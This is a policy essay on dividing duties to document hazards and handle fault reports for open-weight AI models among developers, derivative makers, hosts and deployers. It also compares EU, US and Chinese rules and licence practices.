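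The student could write the card in less than an hour. Its most useful sentence would be a warning that the parent model's safety results may no longer hold, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. Özcan and colleagues note that standard evaluations often miss this weakening. With a free afternoon, the student could also test both models on 100 harmful requests. If the card reported 95 refusals from the parent and 60 from the new model, a law firm would know to add a filter.

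The case is harder if the Welsh model is downloaded 300,000 times a month. It now reaches more people, but it is no more capable and the student has no more resources. The student should add any user-reported faults they have time to confirm, but the model's popularity doesn't give them money for further tests. Companies that profit from the model are better able to pay for those tests, so proportionality alone cannot settle what the student owes.

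The university has staff and perhaps a grant, so it can reasonably test how often the model omits an allergy or invents a diagnosis. A short screening test would probably rule out serious hacking ability. If the university had trained the model on virology papers, screening might not show that it was safe, and the team should consult biosecurity specialists before publishing the weights.

The cost objection is weakest for frontier releases, because a developer that has trained a very expensive model can also pay evaluators. The developer also has some idea of what to look for, because reports on closed models from earlier in the year show which dangers an open model may soon present. Epoch AI calculates that the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Hedlin cites an estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute of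 four to seven months for cyber capabilities.

Information hazards matter most here, so the developer should publish a summary and give the sensitive details to outside evaluators. Testing will also take time, and an extra month would lengthen a four-month lag by a quarter, which is a substantial commercial cost. But the developer must get a bad result before release to be able to withhold the weights in response.

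## Who should bear the duty

Several parties often handle an open-weight model before it reaches users. For example, one company trains it, a volunteer compresses it to run on cheaper hardware, a host distributes the smaller copy, and a software supplier builds that copy into a product for hospitals. If the product outputs a made-up drug dose, each of them can argue that someone else should have publicly disclosed the hazard or read the complaint.

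### Four grounds for a duty

A duty might fall on someone because they know about the hazard, control something that could reduce it, benefit from the model, or can afford the work.

| | Knows | Controls | Benefits | Can afford it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Training, filtering, test results | The release, the original card, the next version | Through paid services or reputation, or not at all | Anyone from a student to a very large company |
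| Maker of a derivative | What changed, but often little about the parent | The new weights and their card | Often very little | Often one person with no budget |
| Host | Download counts, declared parents | The download page, search results, removal | Through traffic and paid services | Has staff, but far more models than staff can read about |
| Company that deploys the model | Its users and their complaints | Filters, tools, choice of model | Through sales or savings | Usually |
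| Body that coordinates reports | Findings from many sources | Whom it alerts | Not directly | Depends on its funders |

These grounds for assigning the duty often point to different people. Suppose a volunteer fine-tunes a model on messages from an unmoderated medical forum, and a supplier sells a product based on it to 50 hospitals. The volunteer knows about the forum but earns nothing. The supplier could pay for clinical tests, but won't learn about the forum unless the volunteer mentions it. The site hosting the model could show every downloader a warning within minutes, but its operators don't know that the model needs one. A rule based only on knowledge would require the volunteer to test a hospital product she has never seen, while one based only on money would require the supplier to describe training data it never had.

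Dividing the duty would resolve most of the conflict. Whoever knows a fact should write it down, because they can do so in a sentence and anyone else could need weeks to find it out. Reports should go to whoever can change the model, product or page concerned. Companies that profit from a model should pay for the tests their own use requires. A supplier then cannot escape the duty by not looking for faults, because it owes the hospitals a test either way.

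Hosts have a lot of control over the model pages on their sites but know very little about most of the models. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, counted 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. Spending five minutes on each would take about 179,000 hours, or 99 working years. A host therefore can't be expected to find the hazards of every model, but it can build pages that display a parent model's warnings and read the reports that users send.

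All four grounds for a duty are weak for coordinating bodies, such as the CERT Coordination Center or an incident database. They did not make the model, don't profit from it and can't change it. They have a duty because they offered to take reports. Someone who sends a finding to such a body may reasonably stop looking for other recipients, so the body should either forward the finding or tell the sender that it won't.

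### Roles along the value chain

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) gives the most detailed published division of this work. The guidance first addressed model providers, the organisations that train models and distribute the weights. After public comments, the non-profit expanded it to cover model adapters (who make derivatives), hosting services and application developers. The guidance assigns most measures to one or more primary actors, and many also have a secondary actor who should consider, adapt or support the measure.

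| Measure | Primary actors | Secondary actors |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and misuse evaluations | Providers | Adapters, application developers |
| Documentation for downstream developers | Providers | Adapters |
| Monitoring of misuse and user feedback | Providers, application developers | Adapters |
| Channels for reporting incidents | Providers, hosts, application developers | Adapters, hosts |
| Moderation of hosted models | Hosts | None |
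| Rules for retiring a model | Providers, hosts | Adapters |

The division gives users several places to report an incident, which helps people who know only the application's name. The guidance sets a general expectation that the actors will share what they learn, but it has no rule for who forwards a report to whom, so a complaint could reach the application's developer and go no further.

The guidance gives adapters only a secondary role in documentation. That makes sense for someone who has only repackaged a model, but not for the volunteer with the medical forum, since nobody else can describe what she added. The guidance partly makes up for this by giving adapters and application developers primary responsibility for use-specific safety measures, including ongoing evaluation.

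Partnership on AI proposes that hosts use structured reporting forms and check whether a model's documentation is complete and clear. For some models, hosts could make this check before accepting the upload. It acknowledges that such reviews could slow public model development and might turn a neutral platform into a publisher. Readers may also assume that a host that approves documentation has verified its contents. Checking automatically that a model card names a parent model and a contact avoids most of these problems.

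Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, offers a simpler principle in *Responsibility follows control*. A site owner who uses Drupal to run a fraudulent website is responsible because the owner controls the site. The Drupal project is responsible for how it handles security reports. Its security team follows coordinated disclosure and tells site owners to upgrade once a fix is available. Buytaert applies the same reasoning to AI. Model developers are responsible for testing, documentation and the decision to release, and distributors for the origin and integrity of files. Companies that build products are responsible for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse.

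The principle is persuasive when applied to products. A model may suggest deleting an article, but the people who built the surrounding software decided whether it could delete the article without a person's approval. Only they can change that permission after someone reports a problem.

Control is a less complete guide to who should disclose risks. A hospital supplier controls whether its product gives dosing advice, but it will choose badly if the developer has hidden a test in which the model recommended dangerous doses. Blaming the supplier is fair only if it had that information or could reasonably have obtained it. The developer's control over existing copies ends at release, but it may keep learning about the model's risks. If duties followed control over the weights alone, a developer that discovered a hazard a month after release would have no duty to warn anyone. It should still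 publish a warning, because it knows of the hazard and controls the original page. Buytaert accepts that control is not the only consideration.

### The EU rule on modified models

The EU AI Act places duties, including documentation, on "providers" of general-purpose AI models. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a person who modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one, and takes on these duties, if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes a significant change when the modification uses more than one-third of the computation that went into training the original (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission expected few modifications at the time to reach that level.

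Modifiers often do not know how much computation training the original model took. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if they cannot estimate it either, they use one-third of 10²³ arithmetic operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and one-third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the modification is. At an illustrative 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a processor would need about 23,000 hours to reach even the lower threshold. Casper and colleagues describe thousands of models as fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and few of the people behind them are likely to have used that much computation. Someone could therefore probably remove all of a capable model's refusals and publish the result without reaching the threshold, while a company that spent months teaching a model Welsh might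 cross it without creating any new danger.

How much this matters depends on whether the one-third figure is a strict limit. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed it. The law firm CMS, in *General-purpose AI models*, treats the figure as a rule of thumb and the significance of the change as the test. On that reading, regulators could still act against a small modification that greatly increased systemic risk. But a volunteer deciding what to write in a model card is likely to rely on the one-third figure.

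A better test for who must publish risk information would be whether their change makes the parent model's card untrue. Removing refusals makes the published refusal rates false, however little computation it takes, so the person who did it should say so. They need not document the whole model again. The EU rule is similarly limited. CMS notes that a modifier who becomes a provider only has to add to the original documentation.

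According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the original developer remains responsible for its model when another company builds it into a product, unless the developer has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU, and the company that builds the product takes on duties for the resulting system.

### The open-source software steward

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for hardware and software, creates a separate role, the open-source software steward, for organisations that support free software without selling it. A steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that provides sustained support for specific free software intended for commercial use and ensures that the software remains viable. A foundation that hosts a project's code and manages its releases could qualify. The European Commission describes the rules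 for stewards as light-touch, and the Act exempts stewards from administrative fines.

Article 24 of the Act gives stewards three main duties, which OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook* sets out:

- They must adopt and document a cybersecurity policy that promotes secure development and the effective handling of vulnerabilities.
- They must cooperate with the authorities that supervise products on the EU market, when asked.
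- They must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, if they are involved in developing the product. They must also report severe security incidents that affect the systems they provide for its development, and inform affected users.

Manufacturers have had to report since 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Stewards must report from 11 December 2027. The dates differ because the reporting rules in Article 14 already apply to manufacturers, but apply to stewards only through Article 24. That article takes effect with most of the Act in December 2027, according to *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024), Springlex's reproduction of the Act's timetable.

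The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs the platform that receives the reports. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, an early warning is due within 24 hours of learning of the problem, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available, and one on a severe incident is due within a month of the initial notification. Each report goes to ENISA and a national cybersecurity team, which normally passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available.

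The regime may not cover most open-weight models. OpenSSF explains that software counts as free and open source under the Act only if its source code is public, but many developers release weights without the training code. The reporting duties also apply only to security problems, so fabricated court cases in a model's output would not trigger them.

The steward role is a useful pattern for AI models. It belongs to whoever sustains a project, even if someone else wrote it. An organisation can be a steward for one project and not another, and it can stop if it gives clear notice to the project and those who rely on it. Authorities cannot demand product risk assessments from a steward, so a steward maintains a feedback route without having to supply risk information. This would suit a foundation looking after a model that someone else trained, because the foundation could answer reports without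 knowing how the developer filtered the data.

Many projects will never have a steward. heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* reports that a steward must be a legal entity, and that most open-source projects have no company or foundation behind them.

### What survives in derivatives

All of these divisions work only if people further down the chain can find what people further up have written. Xu and colleagues tested this for use restrictions, such as a ban on using a model for surveillance. They identified 1,033,781 links between parent models and derivatives, then traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 models with such restrictions. They used a software classifier to look for restrictions in each licence. In a check against 200 licences labelled by a person and an AI model, 96% of the licences it flagged were restrictive, and it flagged 91% of all the restrictive ones.

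The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. Xu and colleagues also found that an outsider could tell from public evidence which terms applied for 38% of models one step from the source and 9% of models seven steps away. The decline was uneven, and the share was sometimes above 50% between the second and fourth steps. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because the share first falls below 20% there. In most cases where an outsider could not tell which terms applied, the derivative's page had no usable licence information.

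Licence restrictions lasted better in software packages. The researchers studied PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, and followed packages under the GPL, a licence that requires derived works to keep the same terms. On a scale where the GPL scores 1, the average restrictiveness of dependent packages fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth. Each package lists its dependencies in a form that software can read, so the chain can still be traced. The comparison is loose because the PyPI figures measure a different kind of restriction, but it suggests that openness alone does not cause the loss.

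To prevent this, the responsible AI licences compared in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) all require derivatives to include the original restrictions. If terms that people must legally repeat disappear this quickly, a voluntary account of a model's faults seems likely to disappear faster, especially since risk information is mostly prose, while a licence is a standard text with its own metadata field.

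Copying the parent model's card, even accurately, could also mislead readers more than leaving it out, because fine-tuning can change the behavior the card reports. A refusal rate of 95%, for example, may be false after one round of fine-tuning. By contrast, a ban on surveillance means the same thing wherever it is copied, the parent's training data remains part of the derivative's history, and a dangerous capability measured in the parent may well remain after light fine-tuning.

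Risk information could be passed on more reliably than licence terms if derivatives linked to it instead of copying it. The maker of a derivative would name the exact parent model and version, describe the change, and list which of the parent's tests they had repeated. Readers could then follow the link to the parent's current card, including warnings added after the derivative appeared, as long as each derivative kept one accurate line identifying its parent.

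Even the line naming a model's parent is often missing. To find parents, Xu and colleagues had to search model card text and repository names as well as metadata. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training datasets in metadata, although the site provides a field for them. Companies leave out parents too. In an April 2026 post to the Open Source Initiative's licence-review mailing list, *Output derivatives clause*, a licence author complained that the coding company Cursor had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 without disclosing it. Customers who do not know which model a product was built on have no reason to look up that model's faults.

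Hosts could require the declaration. Xu and colleagues simulated policies for repositories with no usable licence information. Under one, a repository inherited its parent's terms. This did not move the horizon when the host enforced it for fewer than half of the repositories, because many models have no ancestor with clear terms. Another policy required every targeted repository to have a definite status, and the host treated a repository as restricted if no ancestor had clear terms. This moved the average horizon to 8.5 steps at 50% enforcement and 19.8 at 75%.

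Part of that improvement follows from the definition, because the simulation counts any status as an answer, even an incorrect one. For risk information, a host could require every uploader to name a parent model, state that there is none, or say that they do not know. The host should not fill the gap with a guess about safety. A hospital supplier who saw "parent unknown" would at least know to test the model or choose another.

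### Five hard cases

| Case | Who documents | Who receives reports | Who passes them on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compressed copy that behaves like the original | The uploader names the parent and method; the developer's card covers behaviour | The developer for behaviour, the uploader for faulty files | The uploader, to the developer |
| A derivative trained to refuse nothing | Its maker | The host | The host, to the original developer and any relevant authority |
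| A merger of two models | The person who merged them | That person, or the host if they cannot be reached | The recipient, to the developer of any parent with the same fault |
| A model whose developer has closed | The developer, in a final notice; then any successor | The successor, or otherwise the host | The recipient, to known makers of derivatives |
| A small project that becomes widely used | The author for known facts, companies for their own uses | The author or a steward | Companies, to the author or steward, who alerts other users |

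Someone who uploads a compressed copy of a model has added almost nothing, so a new safety card would only duplicate the original's and soon go out of date. The uploader should still say how they checked that the copy behaves like the original, for example by running the same 100 prompts through both versions. If the copy refuses noticeably less often, it is an ordinary derivative and the uploader must document the difference. The host should show later warnings about the original model on the copy's page, because some people will never visit the original's page.

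Some people have legitimate reasons, such as testing a filter, to make a derivative model that refuses nothing. The maker should name the parent model, state that they removed its refusals, and warn that the parent's published refusal rates don't apply to the derivative. Complaining to the maker that the model answers dangerous questions would achieve little, because that is what they intended. The host can label the model, restrict access or remove it. Partnership on AI likewise wants hosts to monitor reports of abuse and make models configured for harm harder to find. Although the original developer can't document every such derivative, it can easily foresee that someone will make one. If its model is capable, the developer should therefore include worst-case results in the model card. The developer should also receive the host's reports, which may show how its safeguards failed.

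When someone merges two models, neither parent's model card describes the result, even if both cards are accurate. The person who merged them should name both parents and the method, and test the merged model for its intended use. If they haven't tested it, they should say so. Whoever receives a report of a fault can run the same prompts on each parent. If a parent shows the fault, the recipient should tell its developer. If neither does, the merge probably caused the fault, and the person who made it should handle the report. The parents' developers should not have to investigate every combination that other people make.

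People who merge models also need to take care when the parent models' licence terms conflict. Xu and colleagues found that 6.6% of mergers carried a permissive licence when one parent had use restrictions and the other did not, compared with 4.5% when all the parents with known terms were restricted. The difference is small, and the age of the models may explain some of it. Likewise, if one parent's card reports a hazard and the other's doesn't mention it, the merged model's card should repeat the warning until someone has tested the merged model for that hazard.

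A company that is shutting down owes users a final notice that says when it will stop reading reports and names any successor. A buyer that takes over the model's page and name should also take over the inbox for reports, since it now controls the page and may profit from the model. If there is no successor, the host should mark the model as unmaintained and keep the old card available. No one then owes the public new tests merely because the weights still exist, but companies that continue to use the model owe their own customers tests and should send any serious finding to the host so that others can see it.

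In a small project like the Welsh legal model, the student who built it knows the training data but earns nothing from the model's popularity, so the law firms that use it should test it for their own work and report what they find to the student. Someone also has to read the reports. In the earlier invented example, handling 200 reports cost $60,000 a year. Split among 400 companies, that is $150 each, but every company would prefer the others to pay.

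A foundation or trade association could collect the money and act as the model's steward, with the student's agreement. It would read reports, alert the companies and maintain the card, and the student would remain free to stop. Users have another reason to share this work. According to Tse and colleagues, one unresolved flaw can make many applications fail together when they depend on a few base models. A host is well placed to start the arrangement because it sees downloads rising, perhaps before the student does. It could offer a shared inbox once a model passes a published number of downloads. If no steward comes forward and the student has no time for reports, the companies should decide whether they still want to rely on the model.

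## Custom, platform rule, licence or law

Assigning duties to developers, hosts and companies does not ensure that anyone carries them out. Pressure to do so can come from custom, a host's rules, a licence or law.

| | Whom it reaches | Who enforces it | What a developer risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom | Anyone who cares what others in the field think | Peers, conferences, publishers of scorecards | Criticism, a low grade, a rejected paper |
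| Platform rule | Everyone who uploads to that host | The host | A warning label, a lower place in search results, removal |
| Licence | People who copy or change the model | The rights holder, if necessary in court | Loss of permission to use the model |
| Law | Developers above certain thresholds | Regulators and attorneys general | Fines and orders |

### Custom

Custom can apply to a model of any size. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, trained a language model on posts from a politics board on 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racist abuse. He used the model to run bots that posted there, and put the weights on Hugging Face, which blocked downloads. Percy Liang and Rob Reich, who had called for community norms a month earlier, wrote an open letter condemning the deployment, and hundreds of people signed it. Kilcher's reputation suffered, but copies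 of the weights stayed in circulation. The signatories were objecting to bots that posted abuse at real people, and an empty risk section is unlikely to provoke a similar letter.

Conferences can apply pressure more routinely. NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, makes authors complete a checklist and rejects papers submitted without it. One question is whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing models with a high risk of misuse. Authors have to consider the question, but they may answer no, so the checklist doesn't require safeguards. It also applies only to models described in submitted papers and has no force after publication.

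Scorecards such as the Future of Life Institute's index grade the same companies every few months. DeepSeek published its risk policy in December 2026, a few months after receiving a failing grade. Criticism may have contributed, but so may customers or regulators, and no public evidence shows which of them did. A scorecard covering a dozen companies puts no pressure on the other people who upload models.

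Peers also need a standard for judging each other, and several groups have written one. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, ask developers to report risk factors to users, regulators and affected communities through documents such as model cards. Developers may leave out details such as security vulnerabilities, especially if auditors can see them. The profile also assigns each organisation the tasks for which it has substantially better information or ability than others in the chain. It describes certain steps as minimum expectations, but only for users of the profile, so developers who have not adopted it have made no commitment to follow them.

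They hope that once such practices are normal, careful developers will no longer be at a competitive disadvantage. Chae and colleagues give developers a more self-interested reason to cooperate, arguing that weak voluntary governance may invite stricter regulation. That argument will persuade a company that expects to be regulated, but not an anonymous uploader.

### Platform rules

A host's rules apply to students and large companies in any country. Hugging Face currently requires little of either. Its model card template has places for risks and a contact, but Chae and colleagues note that the sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional. Some of the popular models they surveyed had no card or no explicit licence, so Hugging Face evidently does not require those either.

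Hugging Face enforces a content policy that bans material such as malware and illegal content. It can restrict access to a repository or remove it. The policy covers what a model contains or does, so an empty model card does not break it.

The site also lets a developer require users to submit a form with their contact details and accept any terms before downloading a model. The developer then has a mailing list for later warnings about risks. The list omits everyone who gets a copy from someone else, and some users will object to giving their names.

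Suppose Hugging Face made a risk section and a contact conditions of upload. Going by the survey by Chakraborti and colleagues, about 446,500 existing projects would have failed on the first day. The site would have to exempt existing models or give their owners a long deadline. New uploads would be easier to deal with. A form could ask four questions:

- Which model did you start from?
- What went wrong when you used this one?
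- What have you not tested?
- Who, if anyone, reads reports?

Software can check only that an uploader has filled in the boxes, and "unknown", "not tested" and "nobody" would all be acceptable answers. Even answers this short would help some readers. "Not tested" means that the developer did not look for problems, whereas a blank page may also mean that the developer found none or did not bother to write.

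Once a model passed a published number of downloads, its host could require a working contact and have a person check the model card. Chae and colleagues suggest rewarding well-documented models with badges and better visibility, and want hosts to remove, delist or restrict models that people repeatedly misuse. For missing paperwork, a lower place in the search results is a more fitting penalty than removal, because deleting a harmless model over a forgotten form would protect nobody.

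Tse and colleagues regard hosts and the companies that deploy models as the main remaining levers once a developer has released the weights. But a developer can avoid a host's rules by publishing elsewhere. People would still find a famous laboratory's weights on its own website, while a volunteer who left Hugging Face would lose most of their audience. A rule on a single host would therefore bind small developers more tightly than large ones, when it should do the opposite. The rule would work better if ModelScope and other hosts adopted it too.

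A host is a private company that can change its rules at any time, and it benefits from having many models on its site. Developers should be able to see why they were sanctioned and to appeal the decision.

### Licences

Permissive licences grant broad rights to everyone, so a separate policy that forbids some uses conflicts with them. Chae and colleagues explain the problem using Apache 2.0, which covered 223 of their 500 models. Section 2 grants the rights to use, change and distribute the work for any purpose, and Section 4 lists all the conditions for redistribution. The licence does not expressly prohibit use restrictions, but these terms are incompatible with them. If Alibaba releases a Qwen model under Apache 2.0 and forbids a certain use on its website, someone who uses the model that way can reply that the licence allowed it.

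Permissive licences covered 61.4% of the models. Another 17.8% had custom licences that include a use policy, such as Meta's licence for Llama. The custom licences avoid the contradiction but do not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software, which bars discrimination against fields of endeavour.

A use policy outside the licence may also be hard to enforce in the US, where courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, because the user may never have seen or accepted them. Chae and colleagues found that many model cards do not mention a policy at all, which makes it even harder to show that users had notice.

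A duty to pass on documents would not conflict with open source in the same way, because it leaves people free to use a model for any purpose. Apache 2.0 already contains such duties. Anyone who redistributes the work must include the licence, mark the files they changed and pass on the attribution notices in the NOTICE file, if there is one. A developer could use that file today to give the model's name, its version and the address of its current card. Makers of derivatives would then have to keep that attribution as long as it still applied. They might not have to keep a paragraph of warnings, because the clause covers only attribution notices.

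The duty could still conflict with open source if it forbade people to edit the documents. Debian, a volunteer project that distributes free software, decided in 2006 that manuals with sections nobody may alter are not free. A model card that nobody may alter would raise the same objection, and would be out of date after the first fine-tune. Required notices can also accumulate. An early BSD licence required advertisements to acknowledge the authors, and by 1997 Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, had counted 75 such acknowledgements in one operating system. Cards could accumulate just as quickly for a model seven steps from its source. Linking to each parent's card, as suggested in the previous section, avoids both problems.

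Chae and colleagues have redrafted Apache 2.0 for models. Their version replaces the NOTICE file with the model card, requires anyone who makes a derivative to state in a card that they changed the model, and attaches Meta's use policy for Llama 4. Anyone who uses the original or its output to train a new model, and then distributes that model, must begin its name with the original's name. This would reveal much of the undisclosed lineage they complain about.

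The redraft does less for risk information. Anyone who distributes a derivative must pass on the "attribution notices" in the parent's card, a phrase left over from the old clause, so they could apparently drop the list of known faults. The clause also applies only if the parent came with a card. Chae and colleagues' own safety card template has a better rule. Makers of derivatives must document what they changed, and they may refer to the parent's card but not copy it verbatim. A licence could adopt that rule without restricting how anyone uses the model. The redraft would not qualify as open source, however, because of its attached use policy.

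A licence binds the people who receive a model, not the developer who chose it. The Llama licence can require others to pass on the Llama documents, but it cannot oblige Meta to write a candid model card. Only the rights holder can normally enforce a licence, so a patient harmed by a derivative could not use the licence to sue its maker for deleting a warning. Even the rights holder may have a weak case. Chae and colleagues point out that copyright requires human authorship, so model weights may not qualify, which would leave a copyright licence with little force.

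### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to more open models than any other law considered here, but it exempts many of them from the duty closest to publishing risk information. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to inform companies that build on a model about its capabilities and limitations. Article 53(2) lifts both duties if the model has a free and open-source licence and the provider publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. Chae and colleagues say that a model card can often satisfy these publication conditions. The exemption therefore gives developers a reason to write a card, but the required information on use need not mention hazards.

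Providers who qualify for the open-source exemption must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers who don't qualify must give fuller documentation to regulators and business customers, but they don't have to publish it. A licence that restricts use may not count as free and open-source. In that case, a developer who forbids dangerous uses must provide more documentation than one who sets no restrictions.

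The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models, including openly licensed ones, must evaluate and adversarially test them, reduce systemic risks, maintain cybersecurity and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. Mistral signed and Meta refused, though refusal does not release a company from the Act itself. The Code's chapter on safety and security sets these deadlines for a first report, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved:

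| Serious incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Signatories also commit to helping users, downstream companies and other outsiders report serious incidents by telling them about any direct reporting channels. The Code mentions anonymous reporting channels, incident forms and bug bounties as possible ways to monitor a model after release. This comes close to a feedback route for serious incidents, but a user who finds that a model invents court cases would usually have nothing to report under it, because a flaw is not yet a serious incident.

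The Code's copyright chapter has more detailed rules on complaints. A signatory must name a contact for rights holders, let them complain electronically, and deal with complaints diligently and within a reasonable time. The copyright duties also apply to open-source providers. A novelist whose book was used to train a signatory's small open model can therefore expect an answer to a complaint, while a user who gets dangerous medical advice from the same model may have no comparable place to report it.

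Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to withdraw a model.

### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to give the public a way to contact them. They must include it in a transparency report, published before or when they make a new frontier model available, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The report also states the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Another firm, Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), adds that large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. A model card is enough if it contains the required information, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure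 Law* (2025).

SB 53 does not require companies to read or answer messages the public sends through the contact mechanism. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill also sets no particular standards for risk disclosures, and developers need only explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

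Under *SB 53*, the public can also report critical safety incidents to the state. The law directs California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel for reports from both the public and developers, who have 15 days to report an incident. This channel does not depend on the developer's goodwill, but it too is only for the gravest events.

Few open models come under these rules. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. According to the National Law Review, a state agency must review these definitions every year and may recommend changes. Chae and colleagues found that only a few known models were documented or projected to exceed the compute threshold, and all of them were closed.

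Penalties can reach $1 million, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The penalty clause applies to large frontier developers, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A start-up that crossed the computing threshold with little revenue would have to publish a contact, but would not face a fine under that clause for failing to do so.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing changes with legislators that brought it close to California's law. According to the governor's announcement, large developers must publish information about their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one occurred. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department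 of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Like SB 53, the Act is aimed at a handful of companies. It adds a shorter reporting deadline and a second enforcer, but does not cover ordinary open models.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Their general terms would affect open weights in different ways:

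- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. A power to block a model would therefore matter more to an open developer than any fixed test, and it would have to be used before the weights were public.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. That suits open weights better than a duty to report afterwards, because a regulator can still prevent the release.
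- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. For an open developer, much would depend on whether this covered copies that other people had altered.

None of the three would override stronger state laws.

### China's framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework addresses open models more directly than the American laws do, but it is not binding. TC260, a technical committee, released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls TC260 the country's most influential AI standards body.

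TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists weaknesses of both open and closed models. Open models' safeguards can be removed and their copies cannot be repaired, while closed models have opaque safety rules that outsiders struggle to audit. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee recommends that model providers and open-source communities develop shared rules, tell users about the risks and security responsibilities that come with a downloaded model, and specify prohibited uses.

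A developer who ignores the framework breaks no law. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng (文禹衡) describes it as guidance that regulators can still use to assess the companies they supervise. He adds that following it can earn a company its users' trust. A company that needs the regulator's goodwill may find such guidance hard to ignore, but it would matter much less to a volunteer or a developer abroad.

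China also has a binding rule on complaints about AI services. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require companies that offer it to the public in mainland China to provide a convenient way to complain, publish their procedure and time limits, and report the outcome. These requirements cover most of the steps in a complete feedback route and include deadlines, which the American laws lack. A company that runs an open model for the Chinese public would have to comply, but someone who only posts the weights probably would not.

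The Chinese government could still tighten its rules for open models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) cites a July 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping encouraged open source and, in the next of his four points, called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance the two.

### Open models outside all of these laws

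The European and American thresholds count the operations used in training. For a standard language model, a common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only those. The sizes in this table are illustrative, and the last column treats the RAISE Act as already in effect.

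| Open model | Operations | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student's fine-tune of a small model | Very few | No duties as a model provider | Outside |
| 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²² | Below the Commission's guideline of 10²³ for a general-purpose model | Outside |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens, MIT licence | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Copyright policy and data summary; exempt from the documentation duties | Outside |
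| The same model with a non-commercial licence | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Documentation for regulators and downstream companies as well | Outside |
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | All duties, including incident reports | Outside |
| 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | All duties | Inside; most duties depend on the developer's revenue |

None of these laws covers the models in the first two rows, and China's framework can at most recommend that their developers disclose anything. Most models on Hugging Face are probably of this kind. The developer of the model in the third row has some legal duties, but none requires it to describe a hazard or accept a report about one. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so a small model with an unusual dangerous capability could lose the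 exemption if someone noticed the capability.

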